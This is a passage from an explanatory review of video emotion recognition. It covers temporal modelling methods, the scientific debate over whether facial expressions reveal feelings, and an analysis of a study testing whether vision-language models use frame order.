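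| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Trend per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile fades | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | −0.74 |
| Smile appears | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.7 | +0.74 |

Both clips have the same average, but something went wrong for Ana in one and right in the other. The CCC between the two tracks is −0.94, close to the worst possible score.

A typical video classifier works like an image classifier but combines the features of several frames before it computes the label probabilities. During training, the software adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to a clip's correct label. Each clip has only one label, so this procedure doesn't indicate which frames mattered.

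The simplest way to combine frames is pooling, usually by averaging. A pooling model needs to store only a running total and the number of frames. If it encodes each frame separately, it gives identical answers for Ana's two clips, since they contain the same frames.

A recurrent network reads the frames in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each one. A very simple version would store the first reading, then average its memory with each new reading. It would end at 5.5 for the fading smile and 7.7 for the appearing one, so the final values would distinguish the two. Real recurrent networks, such as long short-term memory networks, learn what to keep and what to discard. Because the memory has a fixed size, early frames tend to fade from it, and *Learning from Heterogeneity* (2025) identifies this difficulty with long-range connections as a weakness of these models.

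Attention keeps all the frames available, so frame 16 can draw directly on frame 1. For each frame, the network scores how relevant every frame in the clip is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. A clip of 16 frames needs 256 comparisons and one of 180 frames needs 32,400, which is one reason models sample only a few frames. Attention by itself does not account for the order of the frames, so designers add a code for each frame's position. Without the code, attention followed by averaging would also fail to distinguish Ana's two clips. The code allows the network to use order but does not force it to, so researchers shuffle the frames to check whether it does.

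*Multimodal Emotion Recognition via Bi-directional Cross-Attention and Temporal Modeling* (Byeon, Kim and Lim, 2026) combines several of these methods. An image network that is not retrained turns each frame into 512 numbers. A temporal convolutional network then mixes each frame with earlier ones, at distances that grow from layer to layer. For example, three layers that reach back one, two and four frames cover eight frames in total. Attention links the result to features of the sound, and the model averages over time before choosing among eight categories. The training loss gives rare emotions more weight.

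On the test videos, the model's F1 score, averaged over the eight categories, rose from 0.28 with 10-frame windows to 0.32 with 60-frame windows. The competition's baseline scored 0.25. On the validation videos, 30 frames did slightly better than 60. Longer windows contain more images and speech as well as more movement, so the gain does not show that the model uses change over time.

### Tracking valence and arousal

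A tracking model gives two numbers for every frame or every fraction of a second. It cuts a long recording into overlapping windows, extracts features from each frame and passes them through one of the temporal networks above, skipping the final averaging to keep a separate output for each moment. The model has to retain information about the recent past and, ideally, about how the person's face usually looks. A live model can use only past frames, while a model that analyses recordings can also use later ones.

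Training usually minimises 1 − CCC, often together with the squared error. Squared error alone encourages predictions that stay close to the average, which lowers the CCC. If the reference is flat throughout a window, the CCC is 0 whatever the model predicts, so researchers compute it over longer stretches or over many windows together.

The reference track is also late, because a rater with a joystick takes from about a second to several seconds to notice a change, decide what it means and move a hand. Suppose the rater of Ana's clip lags by two seconds and records 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 6. A model that outputs the true track of 8, 8, 8, 6, 5, 5 would get a CCC of only 0.32.

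The usual remedy for rating lag is to shift all the ratings earlier by a fixed delay, chosen to align them best with the video. This works if all raters are equally slow all the time, but raters differ, and each probably reacts faster to a burst of laughter than to a fading smile. Averaging ratings with delays of one, two and three seconds also makes a sudden change look gradual. A network with enough memory can learn a constant delay by linking each rating to earlier frames, but its predictions then lag behind the video as much as the ratings do.

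### Locating the moment of change

To find when an emotion changed, a program can look for the split that makes each side as uniform as possible. For a split after reading k, it computes

C(k) = Σ (x − m₁)² + Σ (x − m₂)²

The first sum covers the readings up to k, the second covers the rest, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two parts. For Ana's fading smile, the cost is 11.3 with no split, 6.0 with a split after the second reading, 0.67 after the third and 3.0 after the fourth. The program therefore puts the change between seconds 3 and 4, although the annotators' rule in *EmoTrans* puts it at 4.5 seconds. A system can track Ana's face perfectly and still lose marks because the annotators defined the moment of change differently.

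Splitting a noisy track nearly always reduces the squared error a little, so the program accepts a split only if the reduction exceeds a set threshold. Splitting at Ana's shift reduces the error by 10.7, but splitting where a grin shrinks slightly, from 8, 8, 8 to 7, 7, 7, reduces it by only 1.5. If the threshold is low enough to detect the smaller change, the program may also split the track when someone speaks or blinks.

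Researchers can instead train a network on clips in which annotators have marked the frame where the new emotion appears. The network learns to estimate each frame's probability of being that point. Only one of the 180 frames in Ana's clip is marked, so a network that labels every frame "no change" is 99.4% accurate. Training therefore gives extra weight to the marked frame, and often partial credit for neighbouring frames, since annotators rarely agree on the exact one. The network must retain information about the earlier emotion until enough later frames have arrived to rule out a passing twitch. In a live system, waiting for more frames makes detection more reliable but delays the report.

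### Why small shifts get lost

Many emotional shifts involve only tiny facial movements. *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) describes EST, a transformer designed to handle movements too slight to give a network much to learn from. Turning the head moves every point on the face, often further than a fading smile moves the corners of the mouth. Micro-expressions last between 1/25 and 1/2 of a second, according to *The establishment of dynamic microexpression training tool*, and the shortest would fill about one frame at 30 frames a second.

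Recognizing a shift also requires a baseline, because people differ in how they look at rest. In Palumbo and Jellema's experiments, viewers no longer perceived a direction of change when the last face belonged to a different person, which suggests that they had been judging the last face against the same person's preceding expression. A classifier with a two-second window can capture most of Ana's fade, but it cannot detect that someone has gradually become quieter and less expressive during an hour-long meeting.

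The labels also hide emotional shifts. *Dynamic emotion intensity estimation from physiological signals facilitating interpretation via appraisal theory* points out that most recognition models detect only the dominant emotion over a whole stretch of time. If annotators disagree about the right word for Ana's clip, DFEW's voting rule could drop it from the single-label set. A dataset built this way loses some of the clips in which emotion changes most clearly, and training on the rest does little to teach models the order of events.

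Written descriptions preserve the order of facial changes. In *Facial Dynamics in Video*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had annotators describe the facial changes in 5,033 clips and trained a multimodal model on the descriptions. The model reserves some of its limited visual tokens for the main character's face so that it can follow that person in a crowded scene. To score a generated description, the researchers extract its events and find the longest sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the human description. If the annotator wrote that a woman smiles, looks down and frowns, and the model wrote that she looks down, smiles and frowns, all three events match but only two are in the right order.

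## The case that faces and bodies do not reveal feelings

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that people also express each emotion in many other ways and make the same faces for unrelated reasons. Their review challenges the assumption, held by many advocates of both still images and video, that an expression is good evidence of what a person feels once a machine has seen enough of it.

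In their review, Barrett and colleagues argue that facial movements have meaning, but that the meaning of a scowl, for example, depends on the person, the situation and the culture. Researchers should therefore call it a scowl, rather than an "expression of anger", until they have evidence that it expresses anger. The review was written partly for people who apply emotion research. At the time, Microsoft was selling software that returned emotion scores for faces, and the FBI had trained agents to detect emotions from facial configurations.

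### What an inference from face to feeling requires

Anyone who sees a scowl and concludes that the person is angry is reasoning backwards from a movement to its cause. What they need is the probability that a person is angry, given a scowl. Experiments usually measure the reverse, which is the probability that a person scowls, given anger. The two can be very different. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for the backward inference:

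- Reliability: people make the face often when they have the emotion.
- Specificity: people rarely make the face when they don't have the emotion.
- Generalisability: the same pattern holds across studies, situations and populations, including people in remote cultures.
- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person really is in that emotional state.

The cut-offs for reliability and specificity are adapted from those that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner published in 1999. Rates of 70% to 90% count as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

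Suppose a program watches Dev, from the meeting clip, through 1,000 moments of ordinary office work, and he is angry in 50 of them. He scowls in 80% of the angry moments. He also scowls in 10% of the other 950, mostly because he is concentrating. These invented rates would earn a "strong" for both reliability and specificity. They produce 40 angry scowls and 95 others, so only 40 of his 135 scowls, or 30%, come from anger. In general:

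P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

The answer changes a great deal with the rates:

| Invented case | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Share of scowls that come from anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| Office work, Dev scowls in only 30% of angry moments | 15 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 14% |
| Office work, Dev rarely scowls unless angry | 40 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 68% |
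| A heated argument, Dev angry half the time | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |

In both the first and last rows, Dev is eight times as likely to scowl when he is angry as when he is not, so a scowl multiplies the odds of anger by eight. But the odds before the scowl are much lower in the office. Knowing that Dev is in an argument therefore provides information that no amount of detail about his eyebrows can replace.

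Accuracy alone does not show the problem. In the first row, a program that reported anger at every scowl would be right in 895 of the 1,000 moments, but one that never reported anger would be right in 950.

### How often faces match feelings

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or stage an event meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and code their facial movements. Barrett and colleagues relied on a meta-analysis that pooled 76 such studies, covering 4,487 people. The predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The average correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its predicted face was 0.31.

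*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later version of that meta-analysis by the same psychologists, found an average co-occurrence between emotions and their predicted expressions of 0.13 when it counted only full expressions coded in action units, and 0.23 when it also accepted partial ones. Disgust matched its predicted face best and surprise worst. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) puts the meta-analytic figure for anger at about 30%, the rate in the second row of the table.

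Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) disagreed, arguing in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that Durán and Fernández-Dols's analyses show a real link between emotions and expressions. Much of this dispute is about what "reliably" means. A link can be well above chance, and so worth a theory, but far too weak to judge what one person feels from their face. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in the strength of an emotion account for about 9% of the differences in the strength of the facial expression.

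Some emotions are also more closely linked to facial expressions than the averages suggest. Laboratory studies have found a close connection between amusement and smiling, and a weaker one between smiling and other pleasant emotions. A system that reported only amusement would have better evidence behind it than one that reported fear.

Smiling is a less dependable sign of happiness outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which combines raised cheeks with raised lip corners and is often thought to show real happiness. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners produced one, all while interacting with other people. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was engaging with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was. People can also produce this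 smile deliberately when they are not happy.

Specificity is harder to judge because most studies do not report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the associated emotion. That rate, 10% in Dev's case, affects the answer as much as reliability does.

When participants in several countries are asked to show how they would express anger, fear or surprise, their faces come moderately or strongly close to the textbook expressions. Barrett and colleagues take this as evidence of what people believe about expressions, since the same faces are much rarer during real emotional episodes. Observers also perceive posed and spontaneous expressions differently, according to *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025). The posed studio portraits on which classifiers score above 90% therefore record shared beliefs about faces, and AffectNet's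 keyword searches probably favoured pictures that fit those beliefs.

There is little evidence on whether the link between faces and feelings holds across cultures. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in remote cultures during emotional events. In one experiment, Fore people in New Guinea posed the face that a character in a story would make, and American students picked the emotion from six choices. The students did well with happiness (73%) and sadness (68%), less well with anger (51%) and disgust (46%), and poorly with surprise (27%) and fear (18%, about chance). Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, did not label Ekman's photographs of the Fore as he had, whether they chose from nine words or used their own. They took the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face for a threat.

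How people are asked also affects their answers. They match faces to emotions consistently when they choose from a short list, but much less consistently when they have to supply the word. A list lets them answer by elimination. Someone who has already assigned "angry" and "happy" to other faces may call a gasping face "afraid" because that is what remains. Most emotion classifiers have such a list built into their final layer.

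### The difficulty of checking what someone feels

To test whether scowls reveal anger, a researcher has to know who is angry without relying on the scowls. Barrett and colleagues argue that no objective measure can currently show this. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Brain-imaging studies have found patterns that distinguish emotions, but these differ from study to study. Researchers therefore rely on participants' own reports, observers' judgements, or their own assumptions about how a situation must feel.

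In a study that illustrates the risk, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a cookie and then took it away, leaving it visible but out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that infants of that age can express anger. Years later, members of the same team decided that these facial movements indicated distress in general. The movements were clear, but the researchers had no independent evidence of what the babies felt.

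This difficulty weakens the critics' case as well. If self-reports are poor measures of emotion, faces may look less informative than they are, because an unreliable measure lowers any correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, meaning how consistently each gives the same reading. If emotion reports had a reliability of 0.6 and facial coding 0.8 (invented figures), the observed 0.31 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.45, which would still leave about 80% of the variation unexplained.

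### Actors and thirteen emotions

Studies in the basic-emotion tradition often give untrained people a single sentence, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", and ask them to make the matching face. Le Mau and colleagues suspected that this produces stereotypes. They instead used two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who gave professional actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a motorcyclist comes out of a biker bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

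The researchers used 604 of the photographs. A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions: amusement, anger, awe, contempt, disgust, embarrassment, fear, happiness, interest, pride, sadness, shame and surprise. The researchers assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion. Three experts then coded the actors' action units by hand, because the software the researchers tried systematically miscoded some units.

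To compare an actor's face with the predicted one, Le Mau and colleagues calculated a match score:

m = 2 × (action units in both faces) / (action units in one + action units in the other)

One textbook anger face consists of units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips). An actor who lowers his brows, tightens his lids and parts his lips shows units 4, 7 and 25. The two faces share two units, so the score is (2 × 2) / (4 + 3), or 0.57.

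Most categories had a median score below 0.4, which the researchers classed as weak reliability. The exceptions were awe (0.63, but from only two scenes), happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44). They calculated specificity as the share of faces resembling a given textbook expression that came from scenes of the right emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise were moderate on both measures, and none of the 13 categories was strong.

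Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, but about half of all scowls came in scenes of other emotions. Anger scenes made up 128 of the 604, or 21%. A scowl therefore raised the probability that a scene was an anger scene from roughly one in five to one in two. These figures imply that actors scowled in about 8% of the other scenes. If office workers scowled at the same rates and were angry 5% of the time, about one in six of their scowls would occur when they were angry.

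When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the faces became less specific. The average share of matching faces that came from the wrong kind of scene rose from 58% to 77%. Intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once, which may explain part of the increase, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that strong feelings produce the clearest faces.

The study has weaknesses. Le Mau and colleagues took the cut-offs of 40% and 70% from research on how many people choose the same word for a face, but applied them to the overlap between sets of muscles. A median match of 0.44 therefore does not mean that 44% of the actors made the face. The photographs could not show movement, so the researchers had to estimate reliability for pride, shame, embarrassment and amusement by simulating the missing head and eye positions. The actors were also portraying emotions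 for a camera, so their faces show how skilled people display emotions, which may differ from what the same people do when they are upset.

Le Mau and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the scenes by their ratings, to see whether other categories fitted the faces better. It produced 80 groups, of which 34 had moderately consistent faces. Only one resembled the textbook expression for fear, and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. Ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained just two to four photographs, so some of that consistency could be due to chance.

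### Bodies and context

The same study measured how much the scene contributes to the emotions observers perceive. One group of 842 people rated the actors' faces alone, and another group of 845 rated each face together with its scene. Ratings of the scene alone predicted the combined ratings better (a median correlation of 0.84) than ratings of the face alone did (0.66). The face still mattered, and for anger it mattered at least as much as the scene, but for the other twelve emotions people relied more on the scene.

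Bodies can have a similar influence. In 2012 Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Viewers could tell winners from losers by the body alone, but not by the face alone. When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, or the reverse, viewers' judgement of the face shifted towards the emotion of the body, although they thought they saw that emotion in the face itself.

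This result challenges face-reading more than the meta-analyses do, since viewers could not even separate pleasant from unpleasant. *Compositionality in the language of emotion* describes older work by the psychologist James Russell in which people could judge valence and arousal from isolated faces and needed context only to name a specific emotion. The same paper points out that the tennis study also depends on the assumption that winning a point means a positive expression and losing one means a negative expression. A player who has just saved a match point may feel relief, aggression and exhaustion together.

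Later tests have partly confirmed the finding. In *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?*, a follow-up with faces and bodies at moments of peak emotion, faces alone again gave viewers too little information to judge valence. But viewers looked at the pictures differently when face and body clashed than when they matched, which suggests that the faces carried some emotional information. The researchers suspected that people pick up some of this information without being able to report it.

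*Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?* describes a more direct test, in which people had to classify each tennis player's face as positive or negative. They were right for 63.20% of losing faces and 62.29% of winning ones, compared with 50% for guessing. So the face does carry some information at these moments. But with equal numbers of winners and losers, more than a third of the faces judged positive would belong to losers.

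Neither the face nor the body always determines which emotion people perceive. According to the review *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition*, people respond more slowly and less accurately when the two conflict, and the cue they have been told to ignore biases their judgement. Brain recordings suggest that people detect the conflict early, before deliberate reasoning. The body matters more when the face is weak or ambiguous, so cropping the picture to the face, as image classifiers do, removes the evidence that people use in difficult cases.

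Reading the body as well as the face does not guarantee access to feelings, because a slumped posture, like a scowl, has several possible causes. Some emotions may also have no distinctive display. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude as emotions without a unique facial expression, and pride and shame as showing in the body but not the face. It explains displays by how they help or harm the person who makes them. If that is right, people will often feel something without showing it because showing it would do them more harm than good, including in negotiations and job interviews, where users of emotion software would most like to know what people feel.

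### Two replies

In an article published alongside the 2019 review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that the critics had tested too simple a theory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they believe that people express more than 20 emotions through combinations of face, voice and body, and that these expressions vary with culture and situation. If so, still faces showing six emotions are a poor test. The actors' study addresses this view only in part. Raising the number of emotions to 13 did not make faces diagnostic, but the researchers had no voices and could not code the head movements that are supposed to mark pride and shame.

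In 2021 Cowen and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature*. They trained neural networks to recognise 16 kinds of facial expression, then compared the expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries with what was happening in each. Each kind of expression was associated with particular contexts, and these associations were about 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is serious evidence on generalisability, and it makes it hard to maintain that facial expressions are arbitrary local customs.

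However, nobody in the study measured what the people in the videos felt. Barrett objects in *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, a magazine article that Pocket republished, that the system learned from labels that human raters supplied. The study therefore links what raters see in faces to the situations in which those faces occur. Such a link can also hold worldwide and still be too weak to support a judgement about one person. If contented faces were three times as common at weddings as elsewhere, many guests would still have other expressions, and some who looked contented would be politely hiding boredom.

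Another answer is to make no claim about feelings and have the machine predict only what observers perceive, which fits Georgiou and colleagues' definition of expression recognition. Some psychologists make a similar choice. *Jumping for Joy* sets aside the debate over whether a smile reflects an inner state or sends a message to others, and focuses on what observers perceive in it.

On this reply, a high benchmark score is a legitimate measure of agreement with observers, because the labels record perceived emotion. The reply also counters one of Barrett's stronger claims, that emotion software detects physical movements and not their psychological meaning, because a network trained on human labels learns how people interpret those movements. For some purposes, perceived emotion is the right target. An animator may want to know whether audiences will find a character frightened, and the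 character has no feelings of its own to detect.

A score that predicts observers' perceptions does not support statements about the person on screen, and the prediction is only as general as the observers. A system trained on American raters' labels would call the gasping face "fear", which would be wrong about how Trobriand Islanders perceive it. Observers also use bodies and situations, so a program that sees only a cropped face cannot fully predict even their perceptions. The actors' study suggests that such a program would often do better using the scene description instead of the picture.

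Most buyers of emotion software want to know what people feel. An employer who monitors staff for stress has little use for a prediction of how strangers would describe their faces. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the preamble, lawmakers justified the ban by citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues list.

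### Whether time or more people would help

Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, call for research on how people express emotion over time, with the whole body and in context. Video removes some of the errors that make faces unspecific, such as mistaking speech for surprise. It may also show the event that provoked the expression, which helps just as knowing about the argument helps with Dev.

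Video cannot capture an expression that a person never made. If people scowl in 30% of their angry moments, recordings of the other 70% contain no scowl at any frame rate. Changes in expression are also ambiguous. When Ana's smile fades as Dev produces the figures, the figures may have displeased her. But if she was smiling mainly because Ben was looking at her, as the judo winners smiled mainly at other people, her smile would also fade when she and Ben turned their attention to the table, even if her feelings hadn't changed.

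Repeated observations can raise the probability a system assigns to a wrong answer. In the first row of the table, one scowl raises the probability of anger to 30%. If a program treated each frame as independent evidence, a second scowl would raise it to 77% and a third to 96%. Someone reading small print will scowl in every frame, so the program would put the probability of anger near 100% even if that person were calm.

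Pooling many people cancels individual quirks, such as one person's habitual frown, but not causes that affect everyone, such as a slide that nobody can read. Suppose a company uses scowls to track only the average mood of its offices. Staff are angry 5% of the time, and they scowl in 30% of angry moments and 10% of others, so the overall scowling rate is 11%. If anger doubled to 10%, the rate would rise to 12%. If anger stayed the same but harder work raised the scowling rate in the other moments from 10% to 12%, the overall rate would rise to 12.9%. The company would then see a larger apparent increase in anger than if anger had doubled.

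## Do current models use the order of events in a video?

Researchers can test whether a model uses the order of events in a video by shuffling the frames and comparing its scores on the original and shuffled versions. If the score stays the same, the order did not help the model. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) ran this test on emotional clips in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* They concluded that multimodal models treat a video as an unordered "bag of frames", while specialist classifiers use the sequence. The scores are consistent with this conclusion, but also with other explanations.

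### Shuffled clips

Agarwal and colleagues took their clips from MAFW and DFEW. Both collections contain far more of some emotions than others, so the researchers drew balanced test sets of 45 clips for each of MAFW's eleven categories (495 in total) and 100 for each of DFEW's seven (700 in total). They tested eight multimodal models and two specialist models, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE. Both specialist models had already been trained on a large collection of unlabelled face videos, and the researchers trained them further on the remaining MAFW and DFEW clips. The scores below are F1, averaged over the emotions so that each counts equally.

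| System | MAFW, in order | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, in order | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.565 | 0.480 |
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 0.399 | 0.335 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.376 | 0.363 | 0.601 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.453 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.258 | 0.252 | 0.501 | 0.490 |

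Shuffling cut the specialists' F1 by 15% to 16%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 4%, and Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL each scored slightly higher on one of the two shuffled sets. EmotionQwen, a multimodal model built for emotion, was no more sensitive to order than the general-purpose ones. The largest loss among the multimodal models was 9%, for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on DFEW, where it scored only 0.297 before shuffling.

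The specialists still labelled more than half of the shuffled DFEW clips correctly, compared with 14% for guessing, so most of their accuracy does not depend on order either. Shuffling lowered their scores mainly on a few emotions. On DFEW, MAE-DFER's F1 for surprise fell from 0.630 to 0.362 and HiCMAE's from 0.571 to 0.248. Both lost about 0.16 on anger and almost nothing on sadness. The large drop for surprise fits Li and Sereno's finding that the overall course of a movement helps networks recognise that emotion.

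Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 63.3% of the DFEW clips correctly when the frames were in order and 61.2% when they were shuffled. If shuffling changed whether its answer was right on 15% of the clips (an invented figure), the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, and the true loss could be anything from zero to about five points. Order clearly contributed less to Gemini's score than to the specialists', which fell by nearly nine points, but it may have contributed something.

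### How many frames there were to shuffle

Shuffling changes little if a model receives only a few frames. Qwen2.5-VL's in-order score on MAFW matches its score under the study's sparse sampling, about one frame a second, to four decimal places. The model therefore probably received very few frames in the shuffling test too. About a third of DFEW's single-label clips last two seconds or less, according to Jiang and colleagues. At one frame a second, a 1.5-second clip yields two frames, and a random shuffle leaves two frames in order half the time. Specialist models for these datasets usually take 16 frames, which a shuffle will almost never leave in order. If the multimodal models received one frame a second, shuffling changed their input much less than the specialist models' input.

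Sparse sampling can also miss an expression altogether. Agarwal and colleagues argue that micro-expressions, which they put at 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, are often the most important emotional signal. If an expression lasts d seconds, starts at a random moment, and the software samples r frames a second, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

P = d × r, up to a maximum of 1

At one frame a second, the software would catch a quarter-second expression 25% of the time and a half-second one 50% of the time. The average number of frames that show the expression is also d × r, without the maximum:

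| Frames per second | Chance of catching 0.25 s | Chance of catching 0.5 s | Average frames showing 0.25 s | Average frames showing 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 6.25 | 12.5 |

Five frames a second are enough to catch every expression of this length, but 75% of those lasting a quarter of a second would appear in only one frame. From one frame, a model could name the expression but not tell whether it was growing or fading. Capturing at least three frames of every quarter-second expression requires 12 frames a second.

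More frames helped only up to a point. Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen the MAFW clips at 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 frames a second. Scores rose up to about 5 frames a second and then fell, eventually below the level at one frame a second. Two other models, Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, also peaked at 5. The researchers' explanation is that neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so at high rates the model spreads its attention over many redundant tokens and gives less weight to the few informative frames.

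That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out simpler ones. Models may do worse at frame rates that were rare in their training, for instance, and some models run out of space in their context window, the maximum number of tokens they can process at once. Agarwal and colleagues themselves attribute Video-LLaVA's sharp drop to its very small context window.

Newer models do not all show the same decline. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a falling object or a flash on a screen. In a sample of these events, 87.7% lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame a second, 38.3% at 5 and 36.6% at 16, keeping most of its gain at the highest rate. Qwen3.5-27B improved slightly with each increase in frame rate, from 24.1% to 25.7%. People scored 84% on a sample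 of the questions.

### Written descriptions of the skipped frames

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to give the models the missing information without adding many visual tokens. Their method samples frames about one second apart. For each gap, the model receives four frames from in between and writes a short description of how the face moves. The model then chooses an emotion based on the original frames, with these descriptions placed between them in chronological order.

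| Model | MAFW, sparse frames | MAFW, with descriptions | DFEW, sparse frames | DFEW, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.297 | 0.317 |

All three models improved on both datasets. Qwen2.5-VL gave 18 more correct answers out of 495 on MAFW. The researchers call the gains "diagnostically conclusive" evidence that important cues lie in the skipped frames.

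The improvement may come simply from more pictures of the face, since one original frame and four in-between frames make about five frames a second, the rate at which the same models did best without descriptions. It may also come from asking the model to describe the face before naming the emotion. Either would make the evidence weaker. Shuffling the descriptions or describing only the original frames would help separate these possibilities. If the gain survived either control, it would not be evidence that the model was following how an expression develops.

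The study also tested a method that searches for the most relevant frames and discards the rest. It scored 0.241 on MAFW, slightly below ordinary sparse sampling. Overlaying arrows to show the direction of motion did more harm, lowering Qwen2.5-VL's score from 0.245 to 0.179. The researchers attribute this drop to the images with arrows being unlike the natural images used to train the model's visual encoder. A similar mismatch with training data may also explain why the specialist models' scores fell on shuffled video.

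### Rare emotions

Besides pointing to missing temporal information, Agarwal and colleagues argue that multimodal models mistake rare emotions for common ones because the models learn mostly from common emotions, which people write about more often.

Nobody outside the companies can count the emotions in the training data, so the researchers used the frequency of each emotion word in Google's collection of scanned books as a proxy. Across MAFW's eleven categories, the correlation between English word frequency and F1 was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. With Chinese word frequency, it was 0.63 for Gemini and 0.75 for Qwen. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 on happiness and 0.09 on helplessness.

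With only eleven data points, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.94. Another possible explanation is that rare emotions are harder to label. MAFW's annotators were far more consistent about happiness than about disappointment, so a model with perfectly balanced training would probably still score lower on disappointment. The specialist models, which do not learn from captions, had similar difficulties. MAE-DFER scored 0.70 on happiness, 0.22 on disappointment and 0.18 on contempt. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these differences to the imbalance in MAFW's training clips, but noisy labels would have the same effect.

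The researchers' other evidence is the direction of the errors. If two emotions merely look alike, a model should confuse them about equally often in both directions. They therefore calculated

Δ(r, c) = f(r → c) − f(c → r)

where f(r → c) is the share of clips of a rare emotion r that the model labels as a common emotion c. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 26 of the 45 contempt clips as neutral but only one of the 45 neutral clips as contempt, so Δ is 25/45, or 0.56. For anger and disgust, which it confused eight times in one direction and seven in the other, Δ is 0.02.

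However, the same table of errors shows that the model also mislabels common emotions as neutral. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 18 of the 45 happiness clips as neutral and one neutral clip as happiness, which gives a Δ of 0.38. Δ is also 0.38 for anxiety, one of the study's examples of a rare emotion. The model answered "neutral" for 190 of the 495 clips. This looks more like a default answer for faces on which the model detects no clear expression than a preference for common words. Sparse sampling could produce the same pattern, because a smile that falls between two sampled frames is missing from the model's input. The study's explanation fits the errors between disappointment and sadness better, since the model labelled 12 disappointment clips as sadness and only two sadness clips as disappointment.

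Agarwal and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 MAFW clips, with the same number from each category. Its F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.315, two and a half times the gain from the written descriptions, and ten of the eleven categories improved. F1 for helplessness rose from 0 to 0.28, but the retrained model was right only 23 of the 117 times it answered "helplessness", so some of its bias had shifted to that category. The study didn't compare this with training on 1,500 clips in their natural, unbalanced proportions, so it is hard to separate the benefit of balance from the benefit of any training on MAFW.

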